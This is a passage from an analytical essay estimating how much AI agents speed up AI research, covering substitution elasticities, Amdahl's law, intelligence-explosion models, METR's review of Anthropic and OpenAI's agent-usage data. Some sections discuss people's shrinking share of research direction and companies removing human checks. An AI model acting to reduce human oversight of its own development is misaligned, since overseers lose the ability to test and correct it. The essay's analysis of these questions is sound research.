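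The data are insufficient to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. That ratio is 27 times higher, though the two may be based on different definitions of research. Cunningham and colleagues' later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

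Other industries provide an indirect comparison. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and argued that an elasticity this low would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. With equal weights, it would cap algorithmic progress at five or six times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and gives reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI:

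- Economists usually measure what happens soon after the mix of labour and capital changes. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use the input they have most of, and AI agents might reorganise research within weeks.
- The usual estimates describe having more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
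- More efficient methods make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.

Forethought's note concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies partly on the author's sense that a ceiling below ten times the present speed is implausible, so it will not persuade readers who find such a ceiling plausible.

The note's best argument is historical. Over the past decade, the compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of substitution near zero, which would mean that extra labour could barely make up for having fewer near-frontier experiments.

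Researchers don't know whether the important advances show up in small models. Josephson identifies this as a key point of disagreement in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which the efficiency of models' main training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 at frontier scale. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows. Agents could run thousands of small experiments and still undervalue such a change, because its full benefit would appear only in a model too expensive to train often.

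Most of this debate concerns a possible explosion, in which AI supplies thousands or millions of times as much labour, but there is less disagreement about the uplifts that companies might have now. With equal weights, a tenfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas, 2.8 times at the bottom of Forethought's range, 2.4 times with the manufacturing elasticity and 1.8 times if σ is 0.5. With a thousandfold uplift, the same assumptions give speed-ups of 2 to 32 times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* coincidentally gives the same range, with a median of 8, for the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research.

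*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing these claims directly, because experts disagree so widely about them. Companies could also provide better evidence by publishing what they spend on experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Those figures would at least replace the one third assumed in Whitfill and Wu's data.

### Ten researchers or one who is ten times faster

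The calculations so far treat labour as a single quantity, but Greenblatt distinguishes *serial* labour acceleration, in which every employee does everything faster, from *parallel* labour acceleration, in which the company has more employees of the same quality. A tenfold parallel acceleration speeds up progress much less than a tenfold serial one.

Doubling research labour can less than double the rate of progress, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. Its formula for progress raises research effort to the power λ, so when λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

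Copies of one AI model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they have the same biases. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

Some steps also have to be done in order. Suppose an investigation needs ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. A researcher spends four days preparing each experiment and one day running it, so the investigation takes 50 days. Nine more researchers could start nine other investigations, but they could not design the fourth experiment in this one before the third had finished. A researcher who prepared each experiment ten times faster would finish in 14 days.

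Even the fast researcher gains only a factor of 3.6, because the experiments take as long as before. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the Manhattan Project's physicists had thought twice as fast, they would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but the calculations in a single long training run must still be done in order.

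Agents supply both serial and parallel labour. They write code faster than a person, which shortens each step, and a company can run many of them at once, which adds more lines of work. A count of agent-workdays, such as OpenAI's 3.1 for every human workday, is therefore a poor measure of the serial uplift. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten parallel workers are worth one who works 3.2 times faster. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, algorithmic progress would then speed up by a factor of 1.8 and overall progress by 1.4, compared with 3.2 and 2.1 for a true tenfold serial uplift. A true tenfold serial uplift with σ = 0.5 would also give 1.8 and 1.4, so a company that saw disappointing progress might not know whether the cause was parallel labour or a low σ.

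AI labour may be easier to coordinate than human labour. Trammell notes that new agents can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects automation to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

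### Working backwards from a doubling

The same reasoning also works backwards, from a measured rate of progress to the labour uplift that would explain it. Cotra, who works at METR, did this in November 2026 after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Cotra estimates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. The formula for the acceleration factor gives 3 if better methods used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. She then widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

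To estimate the labour uplift behind that faster algorithmic progress, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas production function in which labour and experimental compute are about equally important. This makes output grow with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift is the square of the output multiplier, or a factor of roughly 4 to 9.

Cotra thinks the uplift needed today to start progressing at double speed may be about 10, though she calls this estimate very uncertain. Her reasoning is that each improvement takes more work than the last, and a faster pace uses up the easy ones sooner. Hiring at the old rate was enough to sustain the old pace, so AI has to add more and more labour to sustain the new one.

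Her figure of 10 is a serial uplift, which she compares to a time warp in which each researcher at Anthropic experiences ten days for every day outside. She doubts that the company could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

### Does the twelvefold self-report confirm it?

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra says matches her estimate surprisingly well. The match gives her estimate some support, but people can misjudge their own productivity, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

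People may also report how much faster they do their current tasks, some of which they would never have attempted without AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed gain of 3 times, but median gains in the value of people's work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. If Anthropic's 12 is a speed gain and overstates value in the same proportion, the real uplift is about 6 to 8. That is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, but below her estimate for today.

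Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In March 2026, its staff reported a median uplift of 4. Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company knew what the staff had been asked, and estimated the serial uplift at only about 1.55. In May, a METR (2026) review criticised the size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

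But the sceptics may have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's later estimate. An uplift of 4 would have implied an acceleration factor of 1.5 with equal weights, or 1.75 by Greenblatt's own estimate. Both factors fit Anthropic's statement at the time that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace.

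The estimates based on code are harder to reconcile with an uplift of 10 or 12. Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026 suggested an uplift between 1.2 and 2.8. With equal weights, even 2.8 gives an acceleration factor of only 1.3. Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents to convert the same 2.8 into research and development that goes 1.77 times as fast. Including the part of progress that comes from larger training runs lowers the overall factor to about 1.5. The uplift may have risen sharply between the spring and October, AI may help a great deal with work that doesn't appear in the code, or extra labour may not have caused all of the doubling.

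### The assumptions that carry the result

Inferring the labour uplift from the observed acceleration magnifies uncertainty, because when Cotra squares the speed-up in algorithmic progress, she also squares any error in it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Under the equal-weights assumptions, an acceleration of 1.1 implies a labour uplift of 1.4, and an acceleration of 2.9 implies an uplift of 23. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, which implies an uplift of only 3.2.

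The exponent a matters about as much. For methods to improve three times as fast, the required uplift is 9 if a is 0.5, about 5 if a is 0.7, and 39 if a is 0.3. Greenblatt considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible values of a.

The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on how well labour substitutes for experimental compute. In this table, labour and experimental compute have equal weights:

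| Elasticity, σ | Uplift needed if methods supplied two thirds of progress | Uplift needed if methods supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.67 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

In the bottom row, no amount of labour can double overall progress, because that would require methods to improve at least 2.5 times as fast, and they can improve at most twice as fast. If METR is right about the doubling, and labour alone caused it, then labour must substitute for compute better than the bottom row assumes. The measurement is therefore some evidence against a tight bottleneck, but it is weak, because an acceleration of 1.4 would fit σ = 0.5 and a tenfold uplift almost exactly.

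Even before METR measured anything, forecasters disagreed about the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt put it at about 5.3, and he understood the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about 8. Anthropic wrote in April that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which would be about 40 if it was referring to the staff's figure of 4. The company did not publish its method, but an elasticity of two thirds, close to the manufacturing estimate, would produce a figure of this size. Greenblatt thought an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace, and his formula gives an acceleration factor of 5.4.

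These calculations all assume that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes that assumption. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute along with better agents. If experimental compute had doubled relative to its old trend, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take a labour uplift of 4.5 instead of 9.

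METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Tadepalli calculates that extra experimental compute would lower that share to below 50%. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic's records of how it divides its chips would be a better test.

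If he is right, Anthropic's models have still been improving twice as fast, and the people checking them have no more time than before. But more of that speed would come from people directly deciding how many chips to give to research.

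## Whether the speed-up can build on itself while people set the direction

If agents double the pace of progress at a company, the speed-up could then fade, last or grow. If it fades, the company's models end up some months ahead of schedule but improve at the old rate. If it lasts, supervisors permanently have half as long for each step. If it grows, because better models speed up the research behind their successors, the time for each step keeps shrinking. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder and how much of the work still needs people.

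### Why a single jump fades

The formulas that turn extra labour into faster progress describe one moment. They leave out diminishing returns, which a standard growth model from economics includes:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^(1/r)

A is again the efficiency of the methods, R is research input, which combines labour and experimental compute, and c is a constant. Doubling R doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, but the rate falls as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The returns to research, r, is the number of times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles, so a low r means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

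Steady progress therefore requires research input to keep growing. For methods to become three times as efficient every year, research input must grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year if r is 2, and must triple each year if r is 1.

Suppose that agents suddenly triple a company's research input, which then goes on growing at its old rate. Methods improve three times as fast at first, but the effect fades:

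| Time after the jump | Algorithmic progress relative to the old pace, r = 1 | The same, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The company keeps the gains it made along the way. If r is 2, its methods end up nine times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, a lead of two years' progress at the old pace. If r is 1, the lead is one year.

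To hold the threefold pace, research input must keep growing faster than its old trend, by an extra factor of three each year if r is 2. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights and compute stays on its old trend, the labour uplift must rise ninefold a year, from 9 at the start to 81 a year later. The company could instead buy more chips, since it would also be enough for labour and experimental compute each to grow by an extra factor of three a year.

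A one-time jump in labour doesn't keep research going at double speed, and some forecasts don't account for this. Linch writes that even a one-time jump to double speed could bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. That may be right, but only if the doubled speed lasts.

### When better models do the research

The uplift could keep rising without any further decision by the company, since improving the models also improves the workforce. In a study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson examined the extreme case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips never grows.

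In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers. The first two papers take two months and double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, two AIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four AIs take four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers needed rises only from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Taken literally, a continuation of this pattern would lead to infinite progress after eight months.

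The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. This is the case r = 1. The growth model gives the same answer if AI labour, which rises in proportion to A, is the whole of the research input:

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson call the slowing case a fizzle.

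A fizzle could still be fast. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson say this very roughly matches today's yearly progress from all sources, and it would happen when AI could already do all AI research. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

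### How large are the returns?

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared the growth in algorithms' efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out some improvements in AI, such as new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise them to a range of about 1 to 4.

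They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more compute every year while this progress happened. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a cut of the same size. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, doubling labour multiplies research input by only √2. Labour therefore has to double twice to double research input, which halves r.

Eth and Davidson relied on judgement for the adjustments that put 1 in the middle of their final range. If they had only halved the image-recognition estimate, they would have got 0.7, which means the speed-up would fizzle out. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, the returns also shrink as labour becomes more plentiful, and a loop that starts out accelerating will stop accelerating. But companies keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more likely than in a model with fixed hardware.

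Training time also slows the loop. If every new generation needs a two-month training run, a company can have at most six generations a year, however fast its research is. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. For example, with methods 30 times as efficient, a company could give a model ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they say progress might still depend on long runs.

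Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses a simpler model:

dC/dt = k × C

C is the research capability of an automated researcher and k is a constant. The system improves in proportion to its capability, so capability grows exponentially. Its doubling time therefore stays constant, which is the borderline case where r is exactly 1. Lermen calculates that effective compute already grows exponentially, doubling about every 3.7 months, so his model predicts faster progress only if k is higher than today's growth rate, and he doesn't estimate k.

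He acknowledges that the equation assumes AI can overcome slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns. He cites David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that growth would be explosive and argues that such bottlenecks could prevent it. This is a strong objection to the equation, which has no term for any of them. It is a weaker objection to Eth and Davidson's model, which includes diminishing returns and in which they stop the acceleration only if they are steep enough. Neither model includes a limit on data.

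### The ceiling set by a fixed human share

Both of these models leave people out. Suppose instead that only people can set the research direction, and that doing so took a share h of all research hours before AI. Amdahl's law then caps the labour uplift at 1/h, which is a factor of 10 if h is 10%.

As the uplift approaches its ceiling, it stops rising and its effect fades, as it would after any single jump. With equal weights for labour and compute, an uplift of 10 makes methods improve 3.2 times as fast at first. If r is 2, methods end up ten times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. If methods and training compute each tripled every year before the uplift, that lead is worth about one year of overall progress. If people's share is only 1%, the ceiling is 100 and the lead is about two years. A lead of a year or two is serious for anyone who has to test the models, but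 the loop can't accelerate without limit, even with a high r.

The acceleration can compound only if the share of work that needs a person keeps shrinking. Halving that share from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum uplift. With r at 2, the uplift has to rise ninefold a year just to maintain the threefold pace. People's share must therefore fall from at most a ninth at the start to about 1% after one year and about 0.1% after two.

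The ceiling is higher if more execution can make up for less direction. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, the ceiling for a 10% share rises from 10 to 100, and with an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. A company could then keep speeding up by running more and more experiments with the same amount of human guidance. Whether people's involvement limits the loop therefore depends on whether volume can replace research taste, as discussed earlier.

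Anthropic claims that agents without good research taste would still speed up its work, and that the speed-up would compound. The arithmetic supports a large speed-up but not a compounding one. If setting direction is 5% of the work, the speed-up can be at most 20-fold, unless that share keeps falling or sheer volume can replace good choices. Anthropic brings up Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, a few paragraphs later.

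The economist Tom Cunningham, cited in *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, argues that AI research can be autonomous and still have diminishing returns, so a company does best to spend on agents first and then on people. Many models of an intelligence explosion, including Eth and Davidson's, depend on full automation.

### Is people's share of the work shrinking?

People can remain in charge while making a smaller share of the decisions, if they make larger decisions less often. A researcher who approves every experiment may make dozens of decisions a month, while one who sets a goal for the quarter makes only a few. If agents choose the experiments in between, they have taken over part of the direction-setting. Throughout this change, a company could truthfully say that people set the direction.

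In July 2025, CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss where automation was heading. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of the process in mind:

| Picture | Work left for people | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Falls towards nothing | Keeps accelerating |
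| Fizzle | Falls | Levels off early, because research yields too little |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks that AI cannot do | Faster, but held back by those tasks |
| Expanding pie | New kinds of task keep appearing | Possibly very fast |

The explosion and fizzle scenarios differ from each other in the returns to research. The other two scenarios differ from both in what work is left for people. In the expanding pie scenario, people remain central because progress keeps creating work that AI can't yet do.

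Anthropic's figures suggest that the share of work that still needs people is shrinking. Its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, though a Claude model judged the results. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining work is like the work already automated, which the sceptics at the workshop disputed. They thought AI was doing the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress would only bring it to the next obstacle sooner.

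In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that AI should be able to complete, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with the lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and people hand over direction only when they can trust an agent with a long and messy task. Naam's comparison shows that popular forecasts overstate how far this handover has gone. It doesn't show that people's share of the work has stopped falling, since OpenAI's figure is still rising.

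Competition also pushes down people's share of the work. If people slow an otherwise automated process, a company gains speed by removing them. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".

### What researchers and forecasters expect

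Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Still, 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

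Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers have watched the progress firsthand, but their employers benefit from high expectations, and people who already expect research to be automated are more likely to take such jobs. The sample was small and not random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

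Anthropic described three scenarios in June 2026. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more compute and data may not give AI a great researcher's judgement, or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since no capability it can measure has slowed so far. In the second, which it considers most likely, people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, people could then do no more than 1% or 0.1% of the work themselves, so they would direct the research only in broad terms. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute.

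METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, within a year. That result depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. For that to happen, better models must keep increasing the speed-up faster than the research gets harder, and the work people still do must not hold it back.

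Four days later, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that depends less on compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Research could then continue without people, so the share of work done by humans would no longer limit the speed-up. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

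The group combined several methods, and some of them contain no feedback loop:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

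Removing the feedback delays the result by months. All the methods depend on AI continuing to improve at the work people still do, including research taste, at least as fast as it has lately. They also share much of their evidence. METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast, and an error in it would shift several of these dates together. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of as much acceleration as the report implied below 4%. They could not establish why the model had been so far off.

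Davidson, who co-wrote the analysis for Forethought, draws a narrower conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats full automation and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. He now expects full automation much sooner, but has raised his estimate of an explosion only moderately. He divides the loop into three stages:

- Better models supply more research labour. A moderate gain in capability recently brought a large gain in labour, so he thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
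- More labour raises the total research effort. A doubled pace rules out the tightest compute bottlenecks, but not bottlenecks that appear later, which he had always found more plausible.
- More effort produces better models. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress simply being easier than before, for example in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He takes this as some evidence for higher returns.

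Davidson concludes that an explosion is still far from inevitable. The evidence is weakest for his second stage, because a company that has doubled its pace has not yet tested what happens at ten times the pace with the same chips.

Other people who have seen the same evidence still disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he now expects it by 2030. Later in November he hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

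Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the dispute, because each side can argue that a contrary result is temporary. METR's report changed more minds than one would expect from that warning. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and the analysis behind that finding is among the redacted parts.

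## How much faster AI development has become

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Evidence from other companies ranges from no clear change to a much larger speedup than Anthropic's. Most of the figures companies publish measure the hours agents run, the gains researchers feel or the tasks agents finish, rather than how fast models improve. These figures can all rise steeply while models keep improving at their old pace.

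### What the agents do all day

OpenAI has published the fullest record of activity. At the start of 2026, the median researcher there made only modest use of AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported daily bills of up to $23,000 in November.

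Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, which eWeek calculates as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The total includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. It is a good measure of how heavily researchers use agents but a poor measure of what they get from them, because five subagents exploring the same dead end for an hour add five hours to the total, while a faster model that finishes the same job in half the time lowers it.

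Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's compute also grew significantly over that period, and a team with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without working any faster. The count also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run.

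OpenAI's most persuasive figures on activity show researchers asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers with broken experiments have little reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere, so agents have probably taken over some work that used to hold research up.

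The work agents do has also broadened. In January, they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but still very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these numbers do, because the tasks agents handle worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

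### What researchers report

In surveys, people estimate how much more they get done with AI, which is closer to a measure of progress. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as with no AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so work that only AI made worth doing could not inflate the estimates. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By November, staff were informally reporting a factor of about 12.

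To answer such a question, people have to imagine the week they would have had without AI, and their estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's trial of early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives METR's confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer, so a speed-up was unlikely even after allowing for chance.

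That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that more recent models materially speed developers up. METR can't reliably estimate the gain, because it lost developers who refused to work without AI and because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part. It has since been exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse transcripts of agents' work.

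People may still be overestimating how much AI helps them, even with newer tools. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, close to the time when the trial found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, so 1.3 would be too high by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents were still overestimating by as much a year later, the true figure for March 2026 would be about 1.3 instead of 2.

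This correction is rough because the survey and the trial involved different people, and the value of someone's work is not the same as its speed. But METR expects speed gains to be larger than value gains, which makes an answer of 1.3 during a measured slowdown harder to explain.

Redwood Research recommended that an outside party survey or interview Anthropic's employees, managers and leaders. Outsiders could at least press people on exactly what they were comparing. METR later held such interviews as part of a much larger study.

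### How often agents finish the job

Agents' success rates on research tasks measure progress without relying on how productive people feel. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results from OpenAI's 18 November 2026 update. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

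A hypothetical example shows how such a rise affects a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher spends 2.8 hours per task on average, hardly less than without the agent. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. Agents can therefore improve for a long time without saving much effort and then begin to save a lot, which may be one reason reports of large gains appeared so suddenly.

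People can also rescue a failing attempt, as they did in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. That figure doesn't measure how long people spent helping, which could be a minute or an afternoon.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A project that needs both will still be delayed while people write much of the inference and serving code.

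Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate, and stop handing over tasks they learn agents do badly, which raises it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger, so the 46% success rate can't be taken as the share of all such research tasks that an agent could do. The rise in Anthropic's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, from 26% to 76%, has the same weakness, and the company warns that changes in workload can move its rates in the short term.

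Naam calculated the ratios between benchmark extrapolations and company data. These ratios imply that agents can complete tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best model of early September. The gap exists partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

The 80% standard is also harsh when some of the tasks are impossible. If a fifth of requests were too confused for anyone to fulfil, a perfect agent would barely reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used. His figures are better evidence of how far researchers can leave agents alone than of how much faster research goes, because an agent that needs help every 12 minutes can still save a lot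 of time.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to judge what counts as leading a piece of work rather than helping with it, and people might draw that line elsewhere. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence than the 26% figure itself. A lenient rater could make that figure too high, but would be less likely to produce such a rise unless Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions during that time.

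The 26% share is also a limited measure of how much faster research has become. If people still did as much research of their own as before, and Claude's work, now 26% of the total, were added to it, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times the old amount. Any uplift as large as the 4x or 12x that staff report would have to come mostly from AI's help with the other 74%, which people still lead.

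### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the only detailed outside study of whether a company's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that the data also covered Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

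METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that while METR was there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The company therefore had reasons both to welcome and to dislike a finding of fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

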